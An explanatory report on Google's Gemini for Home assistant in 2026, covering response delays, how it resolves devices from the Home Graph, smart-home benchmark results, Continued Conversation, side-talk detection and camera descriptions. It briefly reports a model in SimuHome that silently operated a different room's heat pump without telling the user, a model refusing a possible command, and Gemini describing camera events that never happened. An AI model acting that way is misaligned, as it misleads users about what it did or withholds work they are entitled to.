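The timer result is easier to interpret because setting a timer doesn't involve a lamp or another manufacturer, so a wait of 20 seconds or more has to come from the speaker, the internet connection or Google's servers. The speaker and the connection are probably not the cause, because the same speaker answered questions about the weather in about a second. Android Central's reviewer thought the delay was "almost certainly a bug" and wrote that Google knew about it. Google had already promised near-instant timers in April and faster ones again in May, so its announcements didn't reliably show how fast timers would be in this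 household.

The new hardware may not help much either. Tuohy expected the Google Home Speaker, with its dedicated AI processor, to be noticeably quicker than older models, but found it no faster than a Nest Audio. That would make sense if most of the delay occurs on Google's servers or on the way to the device. Android Central's reviewer, however, found the new speaker much faster than his older ones for most requests. With reviewers divided, speed is a weak reason for a Nest Audio owner to buy the new model.

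Tuohy tested during the World Cup, in June or July, so her timings don't reflect the work Google did in October and November. Steele (2026), in *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, quotes Brady Snyder of Android Authority, who found after that work that timers and light controls "suddenly feel snappy". A Reddit user who switched in 2025 told a similar story, also quoted by Steele, and thought the latest update had taken the devices "from unusable to usable". These are untimed impressions, but people who had complained about slowness for a year are perhaps less likely than new buyers to imagine an improvement.

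None of the four reviewers timed Gemini against Google Assistant. Gizmodo's reviewer, who used a Nest Mini almost every day, was sure that commands had become slower after the switch, but he had no earlier measurements. A fair test would use the same speaker model, lamp and sentence for both assistants, and video to measure the delay between the last word and the light turning on. It would need dozens of attempts, because an assistant that usually takes one second but occasionally takes ten can seem fast or slow in a sample of six. The tester would also need two homes, either physical or set up in the app, because every compatible speaker in a home switches together. The test will be impossible after 2 August 2027, when Google Assistant stops working on these devices.

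## How Gemini works out which device and action is meant

"Turn off the kitchen" is a normal thing to say to a smart speaker, but it doesn't name a device. The kitchen might have ceiling lights, a coffee maker and a smart plug that powers a freezer, and the person almost certainly wants only the lights off. Gemini has to pick the right devices, check what they can do and write an instruction they will accept. During 2026 Google corrected several mistakes in this process and widened the range of requests Gemini could handle.

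### What Google stores about each device

Google keeps a database called the Home Graph, which its developer documentation describes as "a logical map of your home". It covers structures (a house or an office, for example), the rooms in each structure, and the devices. A device can belong to no more than one room. Its entry includes:

- a type, such as lamp, camera or air conditioner
- traits, which are the things it can do, such as changing brightness or colour
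- attributes, which are fixed details, such as the temperature unit it uses
- its current state, such as how bright it is now
- a label, such as "Bedroom Lamp".

Speakers are assigned to rooms too, so someone in the den can say "turn off the lights" without adding "in the den". This works only if the app lists the speaker in the right room. If someone moves a speaker from the bedroom to the kitchen without updating the app, "turn off the lights" will presumably still turn off the bedroom lights.

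Much of the information comes from device makers. When a user links a lamp maker's account to Google Home, Google asks the maker's servers for a list of that user's devices. Google's *action.devices.SYNC* requires the maker to give each device's type, traits and name. The maker can also add nicknames, a suggested room, the manufacturer and the model number.

A device's name can suggest a different type from the one it is listed under. The sample data in Google's *Identify and sync*, a guide for device makers, includes a colour bulb in an office, which its owner calls "lamp1", and a kitchen power socket called "Night light", which can only turn on and off. Going by type, "turn on the lights" would include the bulb but not the socket, but an owner who has plugged a night light into the socket would probably expect it to turn on too.

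A device's current state is harder to keep accurate because people can also change it with a wall switch. According to Google's *Intents*, Google can query the maker's servers, for example when someone asks which kitchen lights are on, or the maker can report every change as it happens. The Home Graph stores only the states that makers report on their own, according to Google's *Smart Home FAQs*. If a maker doesn't report them, Google has to keep querying the maker's servers.

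Google wrote these documents about Google Assistant, and they don't explain how Gemini uses the data. Gemini probably works from much the same map of the home, since the 2026 release notes mention rooms, unassigned devices and manufacturers' data. Google's newer tools for Android developers also divide a home into structures, rooms and devices with traits.

### The wrong lamp, the wrong room and the wrong city

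On 2 March 2026, Google changed "turn off the kitchen" so that it affects only lights. Before that, the command could also turn off other devices in the room. Google's assumption that people mean the lights is sensible, and a wrong guess now does less harm. Someone who also wanted the fan off has to ask again, whereas the old rule could have turned off a freezer and thawed the food.

The same update dealt with devices without an assigned room. Gemini had been including some of them in general requests about a room, so a command to turn off everything in the kitchen could also turn off a new plug in the garage. Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements* (2026) adds that "turn off the lights" should now affect only the room the user is in. Google's documentation had already described that behaviour for Google Assistant, which Gemini replaces.

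One person can have several homes in the Google Home app, so "Turn off all the lights," taken literally, includes the lights in a holiday cottage. Gemini now limits the command to the current home. The command doesn't specify which home that is, so Gemini most likely identifies it from the speaker that picked up the request.

Google also gave the example of a lamp called "Table Glow", which Gemini had left out when asked to "turn on the lights", apparently because its name doesn't contain the word "light". Gemini now uses the manufacturer's data to identify it as a lamp. But manufacturers already had to tell Google each device's type, so the database should have listed Table Glow as a light all along. Most likely, Gemini gave more weight to the name than to the type. A language model could easily make that mistake because it works with words, but a program that looks up every device of the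 type "light" would be unlikely to.

Four weeks later, on 31 March, Google said Gemini had become "much better" at telling a "lamp" from a "light". It gave no example, but in a living room with ceiling lights and one lamp, "turn off the lights" should normally include the lamp, while "turn off the lamp" should leave the ceiling lights on. Gemini would get the second command wrong if it treated the words as synonyms, and the first if it treated them as unrelated.

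Gemini could also choose the wrong place for weather and local news. According to Android Authority's *Your Google Home is about to get much better at listening* (2026), it could pick up an address from another Google service or from a member of the household who was travelling. A family in Oslo could have asked for the weather and heard the forecast for Madrid, where one parent was on a work trip. Gemini now uses the home address in the Google Home app, so people who move house and take their speakers with them need to update it.

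The names users give their automations can also be ambiguous. "I'm home" may be the name of a routine that turns on the hall light, or just a remark to the assistant. Google said on 2 March that phrases such as "Party time" would start the matching automation more reliably, and on 28 April that other smart-home commands would interfere less with routines. The second announcement suggests that the March work hadn't fully solved the problem.

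### Ocean blue, hot ovens and kick-off times

Since 31 March, users have been able to ask for a light in "the color of the ocean", "the glow of the moon" or the colour of a sports team. Gemini has to turn the phrase into numbers the bulb can use, such as amounts of red, green and blue. Language models are well suited to this task because it draws on general knowledge and has many acceptable answers. Someone who dislikes the shade can ask for another. In May, Google extended colour control to devices other than lights, with the example "Make the humidifier blue".

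Appliance commands leave less room for interpretation. Google's March examples include setting a specific humidity level and "Preheat the smart oven to 350°", which is in Fahrenheit (about 177°C). A week later, Google opened the assistant to 16 countries that use Celsius, where 350° would be hotter than most home ovens go. To interpret the command correctly, the software needs the oven's unit and permitted range, which the manufacturer's data should include.

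Everyday words can be just as ambiguous. On 27 May Google promised more predictable results for requests such as "make the living room a little warmer". Most people who say this want the heating turned up, but "warmer" can also mean yellower light, which many smart bulbs can produce. Once Gemini has selected the heating, it still has to convert "a little" into a number of degrees and add that to the current setting.

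On 17 March Google added alarms that depend on outside facts, such as the start time of a football match. Gemini has to identify the match, find the kick-off time, convert it to local time and set the alarm. A mistake at any step can set the alarm for the wrong time. If the spoken confirmation includes the time, the user can notice an error such as 3 AM. The release notes don't cover what happens if the match is moved after the alarm is set. If the speaker stores only a time, the alarm will ring at the original hour.

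### What Gemini 3.1 changed

On 5 May Google announced that it had moved the voice assistant to Gemini 3.1, which it called its "most advanced model yet". The upgrade was mainly aimed at requests with several steps. Thurrott's *Google Home Spring 2026 Update Arrives With Gemini 3.1* (2026) also describes it as adding reasoning for complex commands.

In one of Google's examples, the user asks Gemini in a single sentence to add the ingredients for paella to a shopping list and tick the spices off a pantry list. Gemini has to come up with the ingredients itself, as it does for Pad Thai, then read the pantry list and decide which items are spices. If it confuses the lists, it may tick off saffron that the family still needs to buy.

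Google also listed smaller fixes. Gemini became better at recognising similar list names, so it was less likely to create a second shopping list by accident. It handled recurring and all-day calendar events better, and Google said Gemini no longer confused AM and PM when setting alarms. Some of these improvements may have come from ordinary software changes that Google released alongside the new model.

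Gemini could handle some combined commands before May, such as "Cancel my timer then set a new one", which Google added in March and which joins two commands of the same kind. On 27 May, Google extended this to sentences that mix blinds, lights, timers and podcasts. Another example from that day combined setting a timer for the chicken, starting the vacuum cleaner and playing relaxing music.

On 2 September, Google added the ability to combine media commands with other kinds of commands, according to *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026). Oberoi wrote that requests such as "Stop the music and turn off the living room lights" had previously led to confused replies or errors. This is puzzling because starting music and a vacuum cleaner together was supposed to work in May. All of Oberoi's examples stop or skip something that is already playing, so perhaps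 Gemini could start media as part of a longer request but not control it once it was playing. Or the May feature may have been less reliable than Google suggested.

It is unclear which model the assistant used by December 2026. The last model Google is known to have named for ordinary voice commands is Gemini 3.1, and it didn't specify which version. At the end of May it mentioned "a number of model updates" without naming any. Keverenge (2026) doesn't name a model either in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes*, which describes the update of 25 November. Google could have replaced Gemini 3.1 without telling users, or it could use different models for different jobs. In March it upgraded the models behind general answers as a separate change.

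### One sentence with four jobs

Suppose someone in the living room says, "Lower the blinds, dim the lights, set a 20-minute timer and start my favourite podcast." Google gave this combination as an example in May. Google didn't publish the steps Gemini follows, but the device data shows roughly what it has to work out.

Gemini first has to split the sentence correctly. Speech has no commas, so "set a 20-minute timer and start my favourite podcast" could also mean that the podcast should start in 20 minutes. Each part of the request then needs different information.

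| Part | What Gemini needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the blinds | The blinds in this room and how far to lower them | The blinds have no room in the app, or Gemini closes them fully when the user wanted them halfway |
| Dim the lights | The lights here that can dim, and their current brightness | A lamp on a smart plug can only turn on or off, or the stored brightness is out of date |
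| Set a 20-minute timer | The length and the speaker that should ring | Gemini mishears the number or changes a timer that is already running |
| Start the podcast | The show, the episode, the streaming service and the speaker | Gemini has no record of a favourite, or the user's streaming account is no longer linked |

A short request to dim the lights can have unintended results. If a bulb is at 65% brightness, Gemini might lower it to 40%. But if someone has since used a wall dimmer to bring it down to 30%, and the manufacturer hasn't reported the change, setting it to 40% will make the room brighter. If the bulb is off, setting its brightness may turn it on.

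The four parts can also fail separately. A problem with the blind maker's servers shouldn't stop the timer, so the assistant ideally carries out what it can and tells the user what didn't work. Wrongly answering "OK" would be worse than giving an error message, especially if the device is in another room where the user can't see it.

Long requests are more likely to fail, even when each part is fairly reliable. If a request had four parts that each worked 95% of the time, and the failures were unrelated, all four would work about 81% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). The 95% is only illustrative, but tests of language models on this kind of command clearly show the effect.

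### Tests with devices that don't exist

*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 language models in simulated homes. The results show which requests are difficult for language models in general. They can't show how often Gemini for Home makes mistakes, because the study didn't test Google's product.

The researchers built 100 virtual homes, each with at least 47 devices, and used an older OpenAI model to write most of the wording for more than 170,000 commands. Some commands were impossible because the device wasn't there or lacked the function. For each test, the model being tested received the state of every device, the available actions and the user's command. A sample prompt in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) lists a bedroom light as on, with its colour and a brightness of 65 out of 100. The model had to answer with an exact instruction, or with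 "error_input" if the request was impossible.

The table shows the percentage of commands that two OpenAI models got completely right. "With examples" means the prompt also contained four sample commands with the right answers.

| Command | Number tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with examples | o3-mini with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device, possible | 6,187 | 46.7% | 74.3% | 83.8% |
| One device, impossible | 6,765 | 79.1% | 87.1% | 88.4% |
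| Several devices, all possible | 245 | 13.9% | 45.7% | 57.5% |
| Several devices, all impossible | 97 | 0% | 61.9% | 64.0% |
| Several devices, some impossible | 4,072 | 2.1% | 23.4% | 38.5% |

The 0% score understates how well GPT-4o did. It often rejected some of the impossible parts of a command, but it never got every part right, and the test gave no credit for partial success. A model could also fail because of its formatting, for example by putting quotation marks around the name of a heating mode. Li and colleagues found formatting errors like this in about a third of the GPT-4o failures they analysed. Adding four examples raised the score from 0% to 62%, so much of the original problem was probably the model's unfamiliarity with the kind of answer the test required.

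Other mistakes would matter in a real house. In one case, a user asked for the air purifier in a storage room that didn't have one, and the model wrote a command for it anyway. In another, the model refused to set a bedroom light to 50% because the light was off. Making a model more cautious about missing devices could reduce the first kind of error but also make it refuse more requests that are possible. Google worked on false refusals, the second kind of error, in May.

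The results also fit the idea that longer requests fail more often because each device adds another chance of error. When given examples, o3-mini correctly handled 83.8% of single-device commands that could be carried out. Multi-device commands that could be carried out involved three devices on average. If the model had an independent 83.8% chance of success with each device, it would get all three right about 59% of the time, close to the actual rate of 57.5%.

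Most of the devices in a house have nothing to do with any one command, but an assistant that narrows them down before it interprets the command can leave out the device the user means. Li and colleagues tried shortening the prompt by searching for the rooms that looked relevant and giving a model only those. The model did worse on commands that could be carried out, because the search often picked the wrong rooms. For about three quarters of single-device commands, the search didn't return the device information the model needed.

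*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that could operate simulated devices and see the results. Half of its 600 tests used impossible requests. In one, a user asked to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that didn't exist. GPT-4.1 turned on the heat pump in the living room without telling the user that the kitchen had none. In a real home, this mistake could be harder to notice than a refusal, because a device does turn on.

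Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model than the one in the May upgrade, completed 76% of the possible direct commands in SimuHome and correctly turned down 72% of the impossible ones. It scored only 44% on scheduled requests, such as turning off the lights in ten minutes. Seo and colleagues trace part of the difference to error messages. When a model sends a bad command for immediate action, the simulator rejects it and the model can try again. For a scheduled command, the simulator confirms only that it has saved the schedule, and the model gets no error message if the command later fails.

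*SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and four universities, comes closest to testing Google's current assistant. It tested 13 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and the lighter Gemini 3.1 Flash, on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. The figures below are for tests in which the models could look up devices as they worked.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
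| Simple commands | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Commands with several devices or conditions | 84.4% | 69.6% |
| Vague requests | 92.0% | 84.7% |
| Scheduled or triggered actions | 64.0% | 48.7% |
| Average across all seven task types | 85.2% | 75.6% |

These scores are not for Gemini for Home itself. The researchers used written commands and their own instructions, whereas Google has to handle speech and can adjust its model and software for the job. The gap between Pro and Flash makes it more frustrating that Google named only "Gemini 3.1" in May, without specifying the version. A lighter model like Flash would usually answer sooner, which matters on a speaker, but in this test Flash failed on about 30% of the more complicated commands, roughly twice as many as Pro.

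Being able to check the home's devices helped most with vague requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.0% on them when it could check the devices first, compared with 72.7% when it received a summary of the whole home and had to answer in one go. If someone says the dining room feels like a steamer, for example, the right response depends on whether the room has an air conditioner and whether it is already running. If the request is still unclear after checking, the assistant can ask what the person wants.

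Larger homes were harder. When given the summary of the whole home, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95.3% in small homes and 83.8% in a home with 135 devices. The 95.3% is the same as its score for simple commands alone, so this comparison may not cover every kind of task. A household with that many devices can make it easier for Gemini to identify the right one by giving each a distinct name and assigning it to the correct room.

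## Continued Conversation and other ways to follow up

Households that switched to Gemini for Home before 21 April 2026 lost Continued Conversation, a Google Assistant feature, and had to say "Hey Google" before every follow-up. Google brought the feature back that day in a new version.

Google said in its launch Q&A that Gemini supported "all the same actions" as Google Assistant. That may have been true of single commands, but Gemini lacked Continued Conversation. Android Authority's *Google finally fixes one of the biggest reasons to resist upgrading* (2026) counted the feature among the missing everyday conveniences that kept some users from switching, and Google called it one of their top requests. Subscribers could avoid the wake phrase with Gemini Live, but they could not use Live to turn on a light until November.

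The old version of Continued Conversation never reached most of the countries that joined in April. Google introduced it on speakers in 2018 and extended it the next year to smart displays set to English in the United States, according to Engadget (2019). Households in France or Japan that used their speakers in French or Japanese therefore gained a feature they had never had.

### The April release

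Continued Conversation is off by default. To turn it on, an administrator of the home opens the Google Home app and taps the profile picture, then "Home settings", "Gemini for Home voice assistant" and "Continued Conversation". The setting applies to every speaker and display in the home and can't be changed for individual devices.

After each reply, the microphone stays on for "a few seconds" according to Google's announcement, or about ten seconds according to the help page. The lights on the device pulse or glow during that time, and users can also have the speaker play a short sound when it starts and stops listening.

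The feature needs no subscription and works in every language that Gemini for Home supports. It works for everyone in the home, including guests. People who want to hear their own calendar or change their own lists still need Voice Match, which identifies them by voice.

Google's help page says that each Assistant user had to turn on the old version. But an older Google help page, *Have a conversation with your speaker or display*, says that it worked for all users if the main account holder turned it on. Guest access may therefore be less of a change than the announcement suggested.

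The microphone doesn't reopen during a phone call, while an alarm or timer is ringing, or when someone plays or controls media. Someone who asks for a song and then wants it louder has to say "Hey Google" both times. Google doesn't explain the media rule, but an open microphone would pick up lyrics that aren't addressed to the device. In June, Google suggested asking for the latest episode from a YouTube channel and following up with "play the next one", but under this rule the follow-up would need the wake phrase again.

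People can end the conversation by saying "Thank you", "Stop" or "I'm done", or by staying silent for ten seconds. Starting to talk to someone else also ends it, but only if the system detects this.

### What carries over from the last request

In the announcement, Google said the old version "simply reopened the microphone for a distinct new question", whereas Gemini keeps the previous exchange. In Google's example, a person asks about the weather in Tokyo and hears that it is 65 degrees and sunny, then asks, "How about tomorrow?" and gets the next day's forecast for Tokyo. Gemini has to use both the topic and the place from the first question, because with only the topic it would give the forecast for the person's home.

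Google's comparison is a little unfair to the old version. The older help page uses almost the same example, in which someone asks about today's weather and then "And what about tomorrow?" Google Assistant must have carried over the topic from the first question. The example names no city, so it doesn't show whether Assistant would have carried over Tokyo too.

The versions probably differ in how many kinds of follow-up they can handle. A language model can take the last exchange as part of its input and use it to interpret the new sentence. Google suggests asking for a recipe, then saying "Give me a different version" or "Add those ingredients to my shopping list". To carry out the second request, the model has to identify the ingredients in the earlier recipe.

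On 23 July, Google set Gemini's memory at 15 minutes across Gemini for Home, much longer than the listening time. *Your Old Google Smart Speaker Just Got a Massive AI Upgrade* (Tim, 2026) reproduces Google's example, in which someone turns on the kitchen lights and a few minutes later says, "Hey Google, dim it to 50%." *Google Home's latest update tackles one of voice control's biggest annoyances* (Horne, 2026) explains that Gemini should understand that "it" still means the kitchen lights. The person has to say "Hey Google" because the microphone closed long before, so this kind of follow-up should work even with Continued Conversation off.

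Google didn't say what the earlier limit was. It must already have been a few minutes for some requests, because in May Google suggested asking how much time was left on a timer and then asking "how about now?" a few minutes later.

A longer memory also means that "it" could refer to more things. If one person dims the kitchen lights and another starts a fan, someone who says "turn it off" ten minutes later could mean either. A separate setting, "Conversation across devices", lets people continue a conversation as they move around the house. This is handy for someone carrying laundry upstairs, but Gemini can infer less about what the person wants from the room they are in.

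### Follow-up or new command

On 28 April, a week after the release, Google said Gemini had become better at telling whether a user was continuing the last request or making a new one, and would ask fewer unnecessary questions as a result. For example, "How about in Seattle?" depends on an earlier question about the weather, while "Turn off the fan", said just after setting a timer, is a new request.

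Google used both examples but didn't describe the errors that led to the change. If Gemini treated the fan command as part of the timer request, it might ask whether the fan should turn off when the timer ends. If it treated the Seattle question as a new request, it would have to ask what the person wanted to know about Seattle.

Words such as "it", "those" and "how about" usually indicate a follow-up, but they don't always make the user's meaning clear. After "dim the bedroom lights", "set it to 20" probably means 20% brightness, but in a room with a thermostat it could also mean 20°C.

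### Telling side talk from a request

An open microphone picks up side talk, which is speech meant for another person. If someone asks Gemini for a recipe and then asks a partner, "Do we have any eggs?", the smart speaker shouldn't respond. Google said the April version was better at ignoring side talk, but gave no error rates and didn't explain the method. Engadget was cautious about the claim in *Google now lets you have full conversations with Gemini for Home* because voice assistants have a history of listening in by mistake.

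Published research shows which clues a system can use. Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, describe a system from the company Attention Labs that makes the decision on the device, before turning any speech into words. It works in three steps:

1. If the device has at least two microphones, the system works out where the main voice is coming from and reduces sound from other directions, such as a television.
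2. A small neural network estimates from the sound of the voice whether the person is talking to a device. People tend to speak to machines more loudly, more slowly and at a higher pitch.
3. Another small network checks the last eight seconds. If someone has just spoken to the device, the estimate stays high. If people have been talking to each other, it falls.

The recent history matters because "do it again" can sound the same whether a person says it to a speaker or a child. When Kim and colleagues removed the third step, the system's F1 score fell from 0.95 to 0.57. (F1 accounts for both missed requests and false acceptances, and a perfect score is 1.) They chose recordings with many ambiguous remarks, so the history would probably matter less on an ordinary evening at home.

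Those two scores are for a version that also used a camera. With microphones alone, the system accepted 83% of the speech meant for the device and 3.8% of the speech meant for a person. A television raised the rate of false triggers from 2.1% to 7.8%, apparently even with the camera. Attention Labs tested its own product on its own English recordings, so these figures may be better than those from an outside test.

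A system can also use the wording of a possible follow-up to judge whether it is meant for the assistant. After a question about Tokyo's weather, "How about tomorrow?" probably is, while "How about pizza?" probably isn't. In *Device-Directed Speech Detection for Follow-up Conversations Using Large Language Models*, a study from Apple, Rudovic, Dighe and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the text of both the first request and the possible follow-up. At a setting that missed 10% of real follow-ups, including the first request reduced false alarms by 20% to 40% compared with judging the follow-up alone.

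Google may do something similar. The company said in its 28 April notes that Gemini could use context to decide when to ignore irrelevant speech, and described this as helpful for people with Continued Conversation on.

*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model through a service for developers. The researchers played computer-generated speech to the model while it was talking. Some of the speech was side remarks, in which the user's voice addressed someone else ("Hey Grandma, I'm fine") and was made quieter and duller, as if the user had turned away. Some was background remarks on an unrelated topic, in a different, more distant voice. The researchers also played real interruptions, which the model was supposed to answer.

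| Model | Answered side remarks | Answered background speech | Answered real interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 70% | 33% |
| Amazon Nova Sonic | 10% | 1% | 24% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o Realtime | 91% | 93% | 78% |

Strangely, the Gemini model ignored every side remark but answered most of the background speech. Perhaps the wording of the side remarks showed that they were meant for someone else, since "Hey Grandma" names its listener, while a stranger's remark on a new topic can look like a new question. If so, a television would cause more trouble than a conversation between family members.

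The result may not apply to Gemini for Home in 2026. Gemini 2.0 Flash is much older than the Gemini 3.1 model that Google moved the assistant to in May, and Google may add its own filters on the speaker. Continued Conversation also opens the microphone after the reply, so the system doesn't have to separate the two voices.

### Knowing when someone has finished

The simplest way to detect the end of a request is to wait for silence, but people also pause in the middle of sentences. *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) found that in recorded Turkish speech, half of the pauses within a person's turn lasted longer than 0.5 seconds. To interrupt no more than 10% of those pauses, a system with a fixed waiting time would have to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn, which would be a long delay for a simple request like turning on the lights.

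Using a language model to judge whether the words formed a complete request saved only about 0.1 seconds at the same interruption rate. In *Less can be More*, Sharon, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from using words. Their system, which used intonation and silence, had a median delay of 0.4 seconds and a false alarm rate of 7.8%. Adding text made it cut in too early more often.

*TurnBench* (2026) found that some detectors that use only sound respond too readily, but this may conflict less with the results of Sharon and colleagues than it seems to. Those detectors mainly checked whether anyone was making a sound, while Sharon and colleagues also used intonation, which often falls at the end of a statement. Silence alone is a poor guide, and either intonation or wording can improve on it.

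Google has worked at least three times on making Gemini interrupt people less. On 2 March it said Gemini would cut people off less often. On 13 April it made Gemini consider how fast someone is talking when deciding whether they have finished. *World Cup scores, better assistance hit Gemini in Google Home update* (Diaz, 2026) reported another reduction in interruptions in July.

Speaking speed helps the system choose how long to wait before responding. Suppose one person pauses for 0.3 seconds between phrases and another for 0.9 seconds. If the system always waits 0.7 seconds, it cuts off the slow speaker and makes the fast one wait longer than necessary. If it waits 0.5 seconds for the fast speaker and 1.1 for the slow one, both can finish, though the slow speaker gets a later response than before. Speaking speed doesn't help with every pause. Someone adding items to a shopping list may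 talk quickly and still stop for two seconds to look in the fridge.

### Missed follow-ups and uninvited replies

A system that ignores more side talk will usually miss more real follow-ups. Suppose the microphone opens after 100 replies. In 20 cases someone asks a follow-up, in 30 people talk to each other, and in the other 50 nobody speaks. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
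|---|---|---|
| Share of follow-ups accepted | 90% | 80% |
| Share of side talk accepted | 10% | 3% |
| Follow-ups answered | 18 | 16 |
| Follow-ups missed | 2 | 4 |
| Uninvited replies | 3 | About 1 |

The stricter setting avoids about two uninvited replies and misses two more follow-ups. Most people would probably accept that, because after a missed follow-up they usually only have to say "Hey Google" again. An uninvited reply interrupts a conversation and may switch something on or off. It can also reopen the microphone, and the speaker may then respond to the wrong person again. *Google Assistant Based Smart Displays Now Enable Continued Conversation* reported this problem in Google's old version, in which Assistant often interpreted speech that wasn't meant for it and might then stay active for longer.

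The rates in the example are realistic. Using only a microphone, Kim and colleagues measured rates of 83% for detecting follow-ups and 3.8% for false triggers. At those rates, the same 100 replies would lead to about 17 answered follow-ups, 3 missed ones and 1 uninvited reply. The researchers also tried a stricter setting for rooms with a television on, which reduced false triggers from 7.8% to 3.4% but lowered the overall F1 score from 0.95 to 0.92.

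Newer models still have the problem. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) evaluated its model on the same test as Google's. The model responded to side conversations and background speech less often than two openly available systems, Freeze-Omni and Moshi, but it also responded less often to real interruptions.

The best setting depends on the household. The looser setting works well for someone who lives alone and keeps the television off, because there is little side talk to filter out. In a busy kitchen where people talk to each other after 60 of the 100 replies, the looser setting would produce six uninvited replies and the stricter one about two. Google's help page lists a sensitivity control for "Hey Google" but none for follow-ups, so the only option for a family that gets too many uninvited replies is to turn off Continued Conversation for the whole home.

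The short listening time also reduces errors. Kim and colleagues describe a hypothetical home speaker that hears 100 stretches of speech an hour, only 8 of them meant for it. If the microphone were always open and the system accepted 3.8% of the other 92, the speaker would reply uninvited three or four times an hour. Listening for only ten seconds after each reply avoids most of that speech.

### Gemini Live

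Gemini Live is meant for longer conversations, such as planning a dinner or making up a bedtime story. A subscriber says "Hey Google, let's chat" and hears a chime. They can then ask questions, change the subject or interrupt without repeating the wake phrase. If the conversation ends, "Hey Google, let's chat again" resumes it for up to an hour.

| | Old Continued Conversation | New Continued Conversation | Gemini Live |
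|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with | Any request | Any request | "Let's chat" |
| Listens after a reply for | About 8 seconds, later 10 | About 10 seconds | Up to 15 seconds |
| Interrupting a reply | No | No | Yes |
| Controlling devices, setting timers | Yes | Yes | From November 2026 |
| Languages | US English | All supported | All supported |
| Subscription | No | No | Yes |

Until November, Gemini Live, the paid mode, was worse for household tasks than the free one. Someone discussing recipes had to say "Hey Google" to set a timer, which ended the chat. Gemini Live also doesn't work during phone calls, while media is playing, or while an alarm or timer is going off.

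Interrupting is the main ability that only subscribers have. The older Gemini model that Lin and colleagues tested handled interruptions badly. It carried on with its earlier reply after 55% of interruptions and took an average of 2.2 seconds to stop talking. Google has since replaced that model, but there are no comparable figures for Gemini Live on a smart speaker.

*Google expands Gemini Live to some of its oldest smart speakers* (McNeal, 2026) reported that the first-generation Home Mini and Nest Hub began to get Gemini Live on 23 July. In mid-September, Google had to deal with a fault on some devices running Gemini Live. *Gemini on your Google Home talking to itself?* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a user's video of a Nest Hub that picked up its own reply, answered it and kept going with nobody else speaking. The user said this lasted about a minute before Gemini crashed.

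Interruptions make this kind of fault more likely, because the microphone has to stay on while the device is talking, and the device has to remove its own voice from the sound it picks up. Google didn't give the cause or name the affected devices, but said it had started rolling out improvements.

Another user in the Reddit thread that Keverenge cited wrote that Gemini had picked up its own confirmation of a timer and set the same timer again. Gemini Live couldn't set timers at that point, so this user may have been using Continued Conversation. If so, the free feature had a similar problem, perhaps because the microphone opened before the sound of the reply had fully faded.

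The November upgrade removed the biggest limit on Gemini Live, which was that it could only talk. Google announced the upgrade in mid-November and began releasing it on 25 November. Keverenge reported that subscribers would get faster, more natural conversations and could set timers, add reminders and control devices without ending a chat. Google planned to release it over several weeks, so some subscribers probably didn't have it in early December. The upgrade also makes mistakes more serious, because Gemini Live could now respond to a remark on television by turning off the lights.

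### Faults with follow-ups

After the April release, Google announced better handling of irrelevant or background speech on 28 April, 8 June and 23 June, again without giving error rates.

The word "stop" caused more visible trouble because it can apply to a reply, a song, an alarm or the conversation itself. In May, Google let users silence a reply without stopping background music. On 23 June, according to McNeal, it made "Stop" and "No thanks" end Continued Conversation when users say them after a follow-up question.

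By October, when some people said "stop" to a ringing alarm, Gemini ended the conversation instead of turning off the alarm. Oberoi reported a fix on 14 October that also covered timers and media. The June change may have caused the fault by making Gemini too likely to treat "stop" as a goodbye, but Google didn't say so. The same update made Gemini give a short goodbye when someone says "Thank you" and stay silent when someone tells it to stop talking.

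Two weeks later, according to Schenck, Google fixed a problem that made speakers say "sorry, I didn't understand" when nobody had spoken to them. This could easily happen if the system mistook a noise or a distant voice for a request. It would be less harmful than carrying out a command nobody gave, but probably just as startling in a quiet room.

The late-November fix was for follow-ups such as turning the living room lights back on, which is almost the same kind of request as Google's July example with the kitchen lights. So the 15-minute memory had not been reliable even for simple commands. Keverenge thought that remembering which lights a person meant would matter more in everyday life than the livelier bedtime stories in the same update.

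## Camera search, recordings and controls for children and guests

Households on the Advanced plan of Google Home Premium can ask Gemini what their cameras recorded and, since 2 March 2026, what the cameras are showing now. The answers depend on how accurately Gemini interprets the video, and in early tests it mistook dogs for cats and described things that hadn't happened.

Google also keeps a record of what people say to the speakers. One person accepts Google's terms for the whole home, including children and visitors who may not know what Google keeps or when a speaker's microphone is on.

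### A question about the past and one about the present

A Nest camera records an event when it detects motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle. With Gemini, an event that would otherwise be labelled "animal" might be labelled "dog barking and digging in garden", an example from Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*. Gemini writes a short and a long description of each event. The short one appears in the phone alert, which may change from "Person seen" to "Person rides bike outside", presumably because the description takes a moment to generate.

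If the camera's microphone is on, the description can include nine kinds of sound, such as footsteps, breaking glass and gunshots, but not speech. Sound alone can't start a recording for Gemini to describe, so Gemini won't describe a window breaking out of view unless the camera also detects something in view.

One of Google's sample questions about past events is "Did the dog go on the couch today?" Gemini has to pick the indoor camera, limit the search to today and look for an event with a dog and a couch. It then answers aloud, and a smart display can also show the clip. People can type similar questions into Ask Home in the app.

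Google says app users can search for events "based on their descriptions", so a search for the dog could miss the clip if Gemini described the dog as a cat. An answer of "no" can mean that the dog stayed on the floor, that the description left it out, or that the camera never recorded the event.

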